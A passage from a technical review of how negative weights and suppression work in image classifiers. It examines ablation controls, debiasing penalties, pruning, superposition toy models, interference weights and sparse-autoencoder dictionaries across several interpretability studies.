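One would expect this pattern if the channels rule out things that are easy to confuse. It is not obvious why interference between features that share channels would be more common for related species. The opposite-sign reading remains possible, because a channel could measure a property that varies among dogs, such as coat colour, with the two breeds at opposite ends.

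The evidence is still a handful of examples. Hesse and colleagues chose three of the eight suppressing patches for each channel by hand, so that each set would show a single concept. The full sets for two of the channels contain several concepts. The researchers think the pattern is too consistent to be chance, but they don't report how often it occurs. One could measure this by checking, across all 2,048 channels, whether the suppressing and exciting classes are more closely related than random pairs of classes.

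In the human experiment by Hamblin and colleagues, people predicted the inhibiting images of later layers much less well than those of the first layer. This is compatible with the pattern here if the relation is easy to see afterwards but hard to guess in advance. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and someone who has seen only Border Collies has little reason to pick Leonbergers. The two studies also selected their material differently. Hamblin and colleagues tested features from a layer without requiring that any class depend on them, while Hesse and colleagues kept only channels that mattered for a class and then chose the clearest patches. A fair test would show people all eight suppressing patches and ask them to tell these from patches of unrelated classes.

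### Why a logical NOT is not suppression

An older method also describes units by what they exclude. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas that match a unit's behaviour. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using photographs in which people had labelled the objects, parts and colours at each pixel. For one unit, they found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

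Mu and Andreas's method marks a unit as active wherever its activation is in its top 0.5%. It searches for a logical formula of concepts that matches this active area, starting with single concepts, adding more with AND, OR and NOT, and keeping the ten best formulas at each step. Each formula's score is the overlap between the active area and the area where the formula is true, divided by the area covered by either. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Ten of the 88 had the form "this AND NOT that", which they call specialisation.

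NOT can appear in a unit's formula even when nothing suppresses the unit. Suppose 40 regions contain water, and a unit is active in 10 regions, 8 of which contain water. The formula "water" scores 8/42, or about 0.19. If 24 of the water regions are blue and none of these activate the unit, then "water AND NOT blue" is true in 16 regions and scores 8/18, or about 0.44. The score would rise by the same amount whether blue water suppressed the unit or failed to excite it. A unit that detects muddy brown water and has no connection to any blue detector would receive the same formula.

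Hesse and colleagues pasted patches containing the excluded concept into images and tested only the channels for which the method had found a NOT. These patches had about the same effect on the channels as random patches. In VGG19, the channels averaged 2.51 with the excluded concept and 2.53 with random patches. In ResNet-50, they averaged 0.15 with both.

The comparison somewhat favours their own method, since they chose the least activating patches for low activation and the NOT patches only for content. But it shows that a NOT in a unit's description is poor evidence for a negative weight. Mu and Andreas didn't claim otherwise, since they aimed to describe where a unit is active.

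### Removing a bias that depends on absence

Hesse and colleagues also tried to show that overlooking suppression causes practical problems. They used ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. A classifier may learn to treat these patches as a sign that a lesion is harmless. To control this bias, the researchers added an artificial colourful patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one.

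One existing remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. For each benign image, the program computes how much the patch contributes to the benign score, and training pushes this contribution towards zero. The model could still learn that a patch is evidence against malignancy, by letting the patch lower the malignant score. Hesse and colleagues therefore penalise both contributions:

loss = classification loss + λ(|A_benign| + |A_malignant|),

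where A is the average attribution to the patch for each score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the version that penalises only the benign score, they double that term to make the comparison fair.

They tested each model on images with the same bias as in training, on images with the bias reversed (patches only on malignant lesions) and on images without patches. The accuracies are averages over five training runs, with benign and malignant images weighted equally.

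| Penalty during training | Same bias | Reversed bias | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| On the benign score | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| On both scores | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a penalty, the model relied almost entirely on the patch. Penalising both scores worked best on images with the bias reversed and on images without patches, where the model reached 0.81, the same as a model trained without the bias. The additional penalty also helped when only half the training images had the bias (0.64 against 0.46 on images with the bias reversed) and in a vision transformer (0.60 against 0.56).

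Hesse and colleagues describe this as effective debiasing, which is true of images without patches. But when the bias was reversed, the best model still classified only 43% of malignant lesions correctly. Hesse and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by its performance on unbiased data, which someone with only a biased dataset would not have.

The experiment shows that it is worth penalising negative contributions to a class score, but it provides less evidence about suppression between hidden channels. The decision depends only on the difference between the two class scores, so lowering the malignant score has the same effect as raising the benign score. The older penalty still let a model lower the malignant score. A model could do this using an ordinary patch detector with a negative weight to that score, without any hidden detector whose function is to rule out malignancy.

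## Removing negative weights from trained networks

In an ablation, researchers remove a weight or a channel from a trained network, usually by setting it to zero, and compare the network's behaviour on the same images before and after. If a negative weight prevents a unit from responding to the wrong images, those responses should appear once the weight is removed. This is the most direct test of what the weight does, but the result depends on what replaces the weight, which images the researchers use and what they measure.

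### The shift in the average input

In the worked example z = ReLU(2a − 3b), let b be active on half of all images, so that its mean activity is 0.5. The weight of −3 then contributes −1.5 on average, and setting it to zero raises the average pre-activation of z by 1.5. On a single image the rise is 3b, which has two parts:

3b = 1.5 + 3(b − 0.5).

The 1.5 is the same on every image, so it has the same effect as adding 1.5 to the bias of z. Only the other part depends on whether b's pattern is in the image. If z responds to more images after the ablation, this may be only because its threshold is lower.

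The control replaces the weight's contribution with its mean. If the weight is −3 and its input b averages 0.5, removing the weight and adding −1.5 to the bias keeps the average pre-activation the same, so z loses only its information about b.

| Active channels | Original output | Weight set to zero | Weight replaced by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
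| b alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both ablations show that without the weight, z responds equally to "a alone" and "a and b". The size of the false response differs between them. Setting the weight to zero shows how z would respond if b were never active. Using the mean shows how z would respond if its input from b reflected only how active b usually is, not whether b is active now. The mean control preserves the average pre-activation but not the average output. If the four cases are equally common, the average output is 0.5 in the original unit, 1 with the weight at zero and 0.25 with the mean.

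The two methods differ most for a channel that is always active. In the earlier example, the channel's activity stays between 9 and 11 and its weight is −1. Setting the weight to zero raises the target by 9 to 11 on every image, while replacing the channel's activity with its mean changes the target by at most 1. A large effect from the first method and a small one from the second would show that the weight works mainly as a threshold.

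The problem grows with the number of weights removed. The curve detector mixed3b 379 has an average pre-activation of about −200, so removing negative weights that together contribute that amount would bring the mean to zero. The unit would then fire on a large share of all images, even if all of those weights came from channels with nearly constant activity. Later layers would receive far more activity than in training, and the network's accuracy would probably fall. This result would show that the unit needs a threshold, which is not in dispute. Removing every negative weight in a network is even less informative, because Wang and colleagues have already proved that there are many functions the remaining network can't compute.

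Removing positive weights lowers the unit's average input instead of raising it, and removing enough of them silences the unit. Comparing the effects of removing negative and positive weights therefore requires controlling for the shift in both cases. This is convenient in networks with batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU, because recomputing the channel's mean after the ablation removes the constant shift. Recomputing the standard deviation as well changes the scale of the response.

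Even with the control, a fall in accuracy doesn't show what the weight did. The network may now confuse similar objects, it may have lost one end of an axis, or noise may now reach the target. Telling these apart requires checking which images the unit responds to differently after the weight is removed.

### What early ablation studies found

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers mostly ablated whole channels, which removes a channel's positive and negative outgoing weights together. They mainly asked whether networks depend on class-selective channels, which respond much more to some classes than to others. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews this work and describes its results as conflicting. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with more selective channels did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. In a follow-up the same year, Zhou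 and colleagues found that ablating selective channels lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class the channel preferred. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

Those gains do not by themselves show that the channel had suppressed the classes that improved, because removing a channel with no negative weights can also produce them. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a spaniel a score of 9 for "setter" and 8 for "spaniel", and one channel contributes 5 to the setter score and nothing to the spaniel score. Removing that channel lowers the setter score to 4 and leaves the spaniel score at 8, so the network now classifies the photograph correctly.

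If several channels perform the same function, removing any one of them changes little, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that a researcher could wrongly conclude that the function doesn't matter. Amjad and colleagues, also in 2018, saw little benefit from selectivity when they removed channels one at a time, but their results from removing channels cumulatively suggested that selectivity helps.

Redundancy is a particular problem for suppression because a ReLU's output can't fall below zero. If a second channel b′ detects the same pattern as b and has the same weight, then z = ReLU(2a − 3b − 3b′). When all three channels are active, the pre-activation is −4. Removing either negative weight raises it to −1, so the output is still zero. Removing both raises it to 2, which produces the false response. Testing negative weights one at a time could miss suppression that the unit depends on.

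Leavitt and Morcos also point out that an ablation removes a channel from a network that trained with that channel in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a channel. They therefore added a term to the training loss that discourages class selectivity. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without any loss of accuracy. In ResNet18, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Similarly, if removing a negative weight damages a trained network, that network relies on the weight, but another network might have learned to work without it.

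### Measuring how one-sided a channel is

Ablating a single weight reveals little about whether negative weights as a group carry a different kind of information from positive ones. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce studied this question in networks trained on ImageNet, in a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. They first measured how closely each channel follows Dale's law.

An automatically generated summary of Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce on the website PaperNotes has more detail than the abstract, though summaries of this kind can contain errors. It gives the Dale index as

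D = max(p₊, p₋),

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positive and negative weights among a channel's outgoing weights. An even mix gives 0.5 and a single sign gives 1. According to the summary, the index starts near 0.5 in an untrained network, rises during training, and is higher in deeper layers. The rise with depth fits the finding by Melander and colleagues that later channels come closer to contributing to a class score with one sign.

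According to the abstract, ImageNet accuracy correlates positively with the Dale index of the output layer. More accurate networks tend to have last-layer channels whose weights to the classes mostly share a sign. The networks also differ in depth, design and training, so the correlation doesn't show that sharing a sign improves accuracy.

The output layer is also where the index is hardest to interpret, because signs there are relative. The channel described earlier, with weights of −1, −2 and −4 to three classes, has an index of 1. Adding 3 to each weight lowers the index to 0.67 without changing any prediction.

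Weight decay narrows this freedom but creates another problem. The earlier channel, which supports one class out of 1,000 and has a tiny negative weight to each of the others, has an index of 0.999 and so counts as almost purely negative. If the last-layer channels in more accurate networks each support only a few classes, those networks will have a high Dale index even though none of these channels is inhibitory in a useful sense.

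Counting signs has further drawbacks. Random signs alone give an average index above 0.5, about 0.51 for a channel with 1,000 outgoing weights and about 0.62 for one with ten. Many of the signs may also be left over from the start of training. *Sign Lock-In* reports that most weights in several kinds of network, including convolutional ones, keep the sign they had at random initialisation, and that signs change mainly when a weight passes close to zero. In that paper's tests, the signs in a trained layer look like coin tosses. They would not if the layer were full of strongly one-sided channels, so such channels are probably a minority or concentrated in a few layers. Weighting each sign by the size of its weight would make the index less sensitive to small weights that never moved far from their starting values.

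Older evidence of consistent signs comes from a setting without a softmax. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) fitted a network with 16 learned features to recorded neurons. For 11 of the features, more than 90% of the non-zero weights to the neurons had the same sign. The paper concludes that when a feature drives a large group of neurons, its negative doesn't drive many. If most of the features were arbitrarily chosen ends of an axis, the two signs would probably be more evenly mixed.

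### Removing the weights of one sign

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce then removed either the positive or the negative weights into a unit, mostly units in the output layer, and generated new images that excited it as strongly as possible. According to the PaperNotes summary, they removed the weights in steps, deleting those of one sign from largest to smallest in size until the deleted weights made up at least a chosen share of the total. With negative weights of −3, −2 and −1, the total size is 6, so a share of 50% removes only the −3, and a share of 70% removes the −3 and the −2.

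Removing equal shares of positive and negative weight may not remove equal shares of input, because the channels behind the weights may differ in how active they are. The units had about as many positive input weights as negative ones, so a difference in number can't explain a difference between the effects of the two kinds of removal.

The researchers generated the images with two generative adversarial networks, each of which turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture. One is good at textures and object-like shapes, and the other produces photorealistic images of objects. A search procedure called CMA-ES tries many codes, records how strongly each picture excites the unit, and moves towards the codes that excited it most. It doesn't need gradients, so it can also be used on living neurons, which was one of the researchers' aims. They produced 20 images for each unit at each level of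 removal.

To compare the images before and after removal, the researchers used other classifiers to represent each image as a list of numbers, then measured how much the content had changed by the cosine similarity between the two lists. They also used an object detector, YOLOv7, to compute an objectness score, which reflects how likely an image is to contain an object of any kind. Finally, they examined which spatial frequencies had changed, where low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and high frequencies to fine detail.

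| Weights removed | Generated image | Similarity to the original | Objectness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Object no longer recognisable; broad shapes disrupted | Falls sharply | Falls |
| Negative | Object still recognisable; background, texture or colour changes | Changes little | Nearly unchanged |

In their abstract, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce describe this as a functional segregation, in which positive weights emphasise objects and negative weights encode context. They report that the result held across the 100 ImageNet classes they tested. It also held in a network trained on unlabelled photographs, though objects disappeared from its images after less removal.

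The abstract reports a sharper split in adversarially robust networks, which are trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes. According to the summary, removing negative weights from a robust ResNet-50 often turned the background white. The images of more robust networks also lost more similarity after either kind of removal. At a share of 70%, the rank correlation between robustness and the change in similarity was −0.51 for positive weights and −0.52 for negative ones. Because these correlations are nearly identical, the evidence for a sharper split has to come from the images themselves, such as those with white backgrounds.

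The split disappeared in networks without rectified activations. In a tanh network, removing positive weights changed the images about as much as removing negative weights, as expected from the sign symmetry of tanh.

### What maximised images can't show

The researchers tested removal on images that maximise a unit, where suppression has the least effect, so these results may understate the part negative weights play in recognising objects.

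In the worked example, the image that maximises 2a − 3b contains a's pattern and not b's. After the weight of −3 is removed, this image still scores 2 and is still one of the best. The only change is that b's pattern may now appear without lowering the score. If b detected spaniel snouts and the negative weight had prevented thousands of mistakes about setters, the new image would still show a setter. If the weight of 2 were removed instead, including a's pattern would no longer raise the score.

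The procedure therefore favours positive weights in any rectified network, regardless of what the negative weights do. This is consistent with the summary, which reports that removing negative weights slightly increased the highest activation the search could reach, while removing positive weights reduced it considerably. Running the same procedure on an untrained ReLU network would show how much of the difference in similarity comes from training.

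The tanh result would also follow from this explanation, so it can't show which explanation is right. A tanh channel can have negative activity, in which case a negative weight raises the target's activity. An image that maximises the target's activity therefore uses weights of both signs, and removing either sign damages the image.

If removing negative weights changes the background of an image but not the object, the original background had probably kept some suppressing channels inactive. This is evidence that some suppressors respond to backgrounds. It doesn't rule out that others respond to rival objects, because an image made to excite a setter unit already had no spaniel in it for the negative weights to suppress.

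A separate problem is that the signs of output weights can change without changing any prediction. For the channel with weights of −1, −2 and −4, removing the negative weights deletes the channel. Adding 5 to each weight changes no prediction, but the same procedure then removes nothing. Because weight decay keeps the sum of a channel's output weights near zero, a negative weight roughly means that the channel supports this class less than it supports the average class. A sky channel may have a negative weight to "setter" mainly because it supports "airliner". Negative output weights would then "encode context" partly because backgrounds are good evidence for other classes.

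Neither the limits of maximisation nor the relative signs of output weights appear in the abstract by Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce or in the PaperNotes summary. A test could avoid the first problem by using maximally tense images and replacing the negative weights with their mean contributions. It could deal with the second by subtracting the average of all class scores from the score under study.

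The results on intermediate layers partly avoid both problems because they concern what the upstream channels respond to. Channels with the most consistently positive outgoing weights had localised, object-like features, while those with the most consistently negative ones had dispersed background features. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the positive channels' features included snouts and eyes and the negative channels' included sky and grass, according to the PaperNotes summary. In AlexNet's first layer, the positive channels detected fine colourless edges and the negative ones broad patches of colour. This is the reverse of the output layer, where positive weights were linked to low frequencies, so that link isn't a general rule.

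Sky may be useful evidence against many of the patterns in the next layer, which would explain why a sky detector has mostly negative outgoing weights. But training could produce the same result even if the weights didn't serve that function. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues prove that, with common loss functions and activation functions biased towards positive values, the average training signal at the start of training pushes the weights in later layers towards negative values. The signal for each weight is proportional to the activity of its upstream channel, so the outgoing weights of a channel that detects sky or grass, which cover large areas of many images, should drift further than those of a channel that responds to an occasional eye.

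This explanation has not been tested for these channels, and *Sign Lock-In* suggests that a drift strong enough to reverse many signs would be unusual. If background channels still had more negative outgoing weights than object channels with the same average activity, drift alone would not explain the difference. Replacing the contributions of those weights with their means would then show whether later units use the information that a background is present or only need the lower threshold.

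### Lesions and the inhibitory surround

The proposal that inhibition makes units selective rests partly on ablation. In their 2024 abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, Hamblin and colleagues report a series of "virtual lesioning" experiments on inhibitory connections and conclude that these validate their account of the inhibitory feature surround. The short abstract doesn't include effect sizes, the connections the researchers cut, or the values they substituted.

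The replacement value matters a great deal for a claim about selectivity, because a constant shift alone can make a rectified unit respond to more patterns. A unit with pre-activations of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for five patterns fires for two of them. Adding 1.5 to each value makes it fire for four, although the added amount carries no information about any pattern. Setting negative weights to zero would have this effect even if the suppressing channels were equally active for all five patterns. The surround account would have much better support if the unit still lost selectivity when each negative weight's contribution was replaced by its mean.

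Hamblin and colleagues predict in their workshop paper that maximally tense images will cause false responses. These responses follow partly from arithmetic, at least when the suppressing layer comes directly before the target. A lesion experiment would add more by showing how many ordinary photographs cause such responses, what they contain, and whether the responses change the network's answer.

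### Pruning positive and negative weights separately

Pruning removes as many weights as possible, rather than just a few, to find what the network can't do without. In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) pruned AlexNet this way for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. This is also a conference abstract, from the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 meeting.

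An earlier method used activities and gradients to score each connection's importance, then removed the connections with the lowest scores. Andrade and colleagues modified this method by pruning positive and negative connections separately, to keep excitation and inhibition in balance. They also used the effect of further pruning on the loss to decide how much to remove from each layer. The resulting circuits used 6% of the original network and were 2% more accurate than the unpruned network.

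Keeping positive and negative input in balance limits the shift in a unit's average input, which also complicates ablation. If a unit receives 10 from its positive weights and −9 from its negative ones, its pre-activation is 1. Removing half of the excitation and none of the inhibition gives −4, and the unit stops responding. Removing half of each gives 0.5, so the unit still responds, though more weakly. A method that ignores sign can upset this balance by accident, and the damage may be unrelated to what the deleted connections detected.

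Andrade and colleagues report that the two changes together gave sparser, more consistent and more accurate circuits than earlier approaches. The abstract doesn't separate their effects, so it is unclear how much the balance between signs contributed. The abstract also doesn't define the accuracy of a circuit for a single category. A circuit can recognise more photographs of setters by also accepting more photographs of spaniels. If negative weights mainly exclude similar categories, a measure of accuracy needs to count those false acceptances.

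On average, the circuits kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in layer 6, AlexNet's first fully connected layer. In that layer, the median connection appeared in 3 of the 1,000 circuits. In the later fully connected layers, many connections were used almost exclusively for either animate or inanimate categories.

If negative weights are as specialised as connections in general, ablation studies have to report the effect of removing them on each category. Suppose that removing one weight lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on each of three categories and has no effect on the others. Accuracy over all 1,000 categories, with equal numbers of images in each, would fall by only 0.03 points, and someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the weight does nothing.

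## Suppression that only cancels interference between features

Ablation alone can't distinguish a negative weight that rules out a similar pattern from one that only cancels interference between features in the same channels. Researchers can separate the two cases in small models trained on artificial data, because they know what the model should compute from each feature.

### How features come to share channels

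Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small ReLU networks to find out when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Their first model squeezes a list of feature values x through a narrower layer and tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The simplest case has two features and a single hidden number. With W = (1, −1) and no bias, the hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the outputs are 1 and 0, which is correct. The model is also correct when only x₂ is active. But if both features are 1, the hidden number is 0, so both outputs are wrongly 0.

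The harm from two features sharing a dimension depends on how often both are active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.01%. Elhage and colleagues gave a model five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were often active, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

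In the two-feature case, x₁ and x₂ are independent and can occur together, yet x₂ has a weight of −1 to the output for x₁. Superposition can therefore produce a negative weight that makes x₂ look like evidence against x₁, or makes the two features look like opposite ends of one axis.

ReLU also explains why these weights tend to be negative. When x₁ is absent and x₂ lowers its output below zero, ReLU sets the output to zero, which is correct, whereas raising the output would produce a false positive. A model that has to accept some interference therefore does better when it is negative.

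### A negative weight that repairs a shared unit

The hidden layer in that model has no ReLU, unlike a layer of channels in a convolutional network. For a closer comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained models with a rectified hidden layer to compute the absolute value of each feature. A single feature needs two hidden units, one for each sign. When they gave a model 100 features and only 40 units, and made the features rare enough, the units began to share features.

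In one such model they found a pattern that they call asymmetric superposition with inhibition. Using the weights from their illustration, one hidden unit computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂),

and has a weight of ½ to the first output and 2 to the second. The unit responds to positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. If x₁ = 1 alone, h₁ is 2 and adds 1 to the first output, as it should. If x₂ = −1 alone, h₁ is ½ and adds 1 to the second output, which is also right. However, x₁ = 1 also adds 4 to the second output, which should be 0. The error in the other direction is only ¼.

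Another hidden unit removes the large error by strongly inhibiting the second output. To complete the example with invented numbers, let h₂ = ReLU(x₁), with a weight of −5 to the second output. The correct values are in brackets.

| Input | First output | Second output | Second output without the weight −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 4 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.25 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 |
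| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 1.25 (1) | 0 (1) | 5 |

When x₁ is active alone, a weight of −4 would exactly cancel the error, and overshooting has no effect because the output's ReLU sets negative values to zero. The overshoot causes an error only in the last row, where both features are active and the model fails to detect x₂.

Sharing the unit equally, with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 1, would produce a false response of 1 for either feature alone. The squared errors in the first two rows would add up to 2, whereas those of the asymmetric version with its repair total about 0.06. The repair saves no units in this simplified example, because h₂ could carry x₁ to the first output itself. A network benefits from this arrangement only if the repairing unit also has other uses.

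The absolute value of x₂ doesn't depend on x₁, and a model with enough units wouldn't need the negative weight. But someone who examined these channels without knowing the task would probably conclude that h₂ detects x₁ as evidence against the second output. The input x₁ = 1 would look like a perfect example of a tense image, with an excitation of 4 and a suppression of −5.

### Absolute value and XOR with too few units

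Hamblin and colleagues used the same kind of model to test whether interference can produce misleading attributions. They trained networks to compute the absolute value of six independent features, using 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden units. Twelve is exactly enough to give each feature its own pair of units. Each feature was zero 99% of the time. For each network size, they kept the best of 1,000 training runs from different random starts.

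They then activated one feature at a time and added up the positive and negative attributions from the hidden layer to each output. With 12 units, a feature excited its own output and had no effect on the others. With fewer units, a feature also excited and suppressed the outputs of unrelated features. Excitation exceeded suppression only at the correct output, so the models still gave roughly the right answers.

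The other task, XOR on six pairs of inputs, requires negative weights. Some suppression appeared even with 12 units. When both inputs of a pair were on, a hidden unit that computed "or" excited the pair's output and a unit that computed "and" suppressed it. The function itself requires this suppression, which affected only the pair's own output. With fewer units, large opposing attributions to the other outputs also appeared.

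In the narrow XOR networks, both kinds of suppression look alike in the attributions and can be told apart only by knowing the task. Compression also made these networks less accurate. When Hamblin and colleagues tested every combination of inputs, the 12-unit networks made no errors, while the smaller ones made more errors as the number of active features grew.

These results show that interference can cause opposing attributions, but not how much interference a trained image classifier contains. The features in the toy tasks were independent and extremely rare, which favours superposition. Choosing the best of 1,000 runs also selects for unusually efficient solutions.

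### Many units, the same images

In a real classifier nobody knows the correct features in advance, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of interference. If a feature is spread over many upstream channels, most units in the next layer will have both positive and negative weights from those channels. An image containing the feature will then both excite and suppress most of those units, so the same images should have large attributions for many different units. The effect should be stronger in deep layers, because early features such as edges are common and so less suited to sharing channels.

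For n units, they selected the m images with the largest total attribution to each, ignoring signs, and measured

U = (number of different images selected) / (n × m).

With 20 units and 100 images each, U is 1 if all 2,000 selections are different and 0.05 if every unit selects the same 100.

At every depth of InceptionV1, the images that most strongly activated 20 random units were almost all different. When the researchers instead selected images by the size of their attributions, U fell substantially in the deeper layers. The same happened with features found by clustering. A unit that has large attributions on an image but does not respond especially strongly must be receiving a lot of suppression, so the images that units share are plausible candidates for interference.

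The decline was smaller when the researchers measured size as the square root of the sum of squared attributions rather than as the sum of absolute values. One attribution of 4 has a size of 4 by either measure, but sixteen attributions of 1 have a size of 16 by the sum and 4 by the square root. The square-root measure therefore gives less weight to attributions spread thinly over many channels, as those from interference should be.

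One objection is that the shared images might simply contain many features. Hamblin and colleagues examined the images that ranked in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features, and found that each showed one salient thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. But a network can detect many features in one thing, such as the eyes, fur, ears and snout in a dog's face.

The measure is also sensitive to how active the upstream layer is. If an image doubles the activity of every upstream channel, it doubles the attributions to every unit in the next layer, whether or not any features share channels. Some images could rank highly for most units for this reason alone. Hamblin and colleagues don't report dividing each attribution by the layer's total activity, which would remove this effect, or computing U for an untrained network, which would show how much of the overlap arises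 without learned features.

Functional suppression is less likely to explain so much sharing. Units that detect dog breeds may well need to exclude other dogs, but a dog's face is unlikely to resemble the targets of as many as 15 of 20 randomly chosen units.

### Splitting channels into features

The missing ingredient is a list of the features themselves. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that a clean account of inhibition in deep layers will probably require methods that disentangle them. The main candidate is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activity h as

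h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each dᵢ is a direction in the space of channels and each fᵢ says how active that feature is. Training penalises activity in the fᵢ, so only a few are non-zero on any input. The set of directions is called a dictionary.

Liv Gorton applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. One channel, mixed3b 359, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger, which suggests the channel carries two separate features. Another channel, which detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

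The paper doesn't examine how these features suppress one another. Gorton mentions negative weights only to exclude them when measuring how much of a feature lies in one branch of the layer. Those weights link a feature to the channels that represent it, not to features in the next layer.

A dictionary would let researchers replace the weights between channels with weights between features. If a target has weights w from the upstream channels, its weight from feature i is w·dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. This is the sum of the feature's effects through every channel. In the absolute-value example, positive x₁ has the direction (2, 1) in the two hidden units and negative x₂ has the direction (½, 0). The second output has weights of 2 and −5 from those units, so its weight from positive x₁ is 2 × 2 − 5 × 1 = −1 and its weight from negative x₂ is 2 × ½ = 1. Most of the −5 disappears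 because it was cancelling the positive effect of x₁ through the first unit.

The same arithmetic can hide suppression that the task requires. The XOR network given earlier has two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with output weights of 1 and −2. When both inputs are on, the hidden units have activities of 2 and 1. A dictionary with a separate direction for each unit preserves the weight of −2. But a sparse dictionary can describe the same activity with a single feature, "both inputs on", whose direction is (2, 1). Its weight to the output is 2 − 2 = 0, so the suppression no longer appears in the weights. The penalty on active features favours the single feature. A feature for a whole spaniel could similarly combine ears that excite a setter unit with a snout that suppresses it.

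### Interference weights

Even with a good dictionary, some weights between features will be by-products, like the −1 that remained in the absolute-value example. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two ways to define these by-products. One compares each weight with the value it would have in an ideal network without superposition. The other removes the weight and counts it as interference if the network's error on its training task doesn't rise.

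By this second definition, the −1 from x₁ to the second output is interference. When only x₁ is active, removing this weight leaves the output at 0. When both features are active, removing it corrects the output from 0 to 1. But removing the weight of −5 between the channels produces a false response of 4, so that weight passes the same test. An ablation of channel weights can therefore make suppression look functional when the corresponding weight between features is useless.

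Olah and colleagues also trained two models from different random starts, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights the task required were positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing training runs could therefore help identify interference in larger networks, if researchers can match features between runs. In a harder task, the required and interference weights overlapped in size, so a minimum size would not separate them.

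Olah and colleagues' most relevant result for inhibition comes from two groups of features that never occurred together. Some weights between the groups became strongly negative. On the training data, these weights only pushed outputs that should have been zero further below zero, but an interpreter could mistake them for competition between the groups. The researchers describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

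*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure called effective interference, which accounts for co-occurrence. It is zero for two features that are never active together, however much their directions overlap. In a simple case, it equals the overlap times the probability that both are active, so an overlap of −0.6 between features that occur together on one input in 1,000 gives an effective interference of −0.0006. The measure is useful for discounting large weights that rarely matter, but it would not detect the error in the absolute-value example, which arises when x₁ is active and x₂ is not.

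Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the ablation test to a trained one-layer language model. They rewrote the model in terms of words, word fragments and dictionary features, then measured how removing individual weights changed its error. For the fragment "IN", the largest weight directly to an output raised the score of "utions" as a continuation, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight only did harm.

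Some negative weights in the same model are useful. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, and its most helpful weights include strong negative ones from spaces and other blank characters. These weights raise how much evidence the feature needs from the surrounding text. Without them, it would respond to blank characters in the same contexts. The feature's largest positive weights come from the position in the text, but a second route largely cancels them and leaves a nearly constant effect, so reading only the largest weights would have given the wrong explanation of this feature.

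Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's outputs barely hurt its performance. But in a random sample of individual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so even in a tiny model, interference accounts for only part of the difficulty. Their test needs enormous amounts of data, and neither they nor Olah and colleagues applied it to an image classifier.

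### One signed feature or two

Whether opposite patterns count as one feature or two also depends on the choice of dictionary. Most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative activities, so they need two features for an axis such as "pressure too high" against "pressure too low". Sparse coding, which came earlier, allowed activities of either sign, as do recent methods such as AbsTopK (2025).

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) argues that using two features for one axis wastes capacity. If a share p of all features form opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many entries. Each entry requires a few extra parameters, but in a layer with 2,048 dimensions the signed dictionary has fewer parameters overall once p exceeds about 0.3%.

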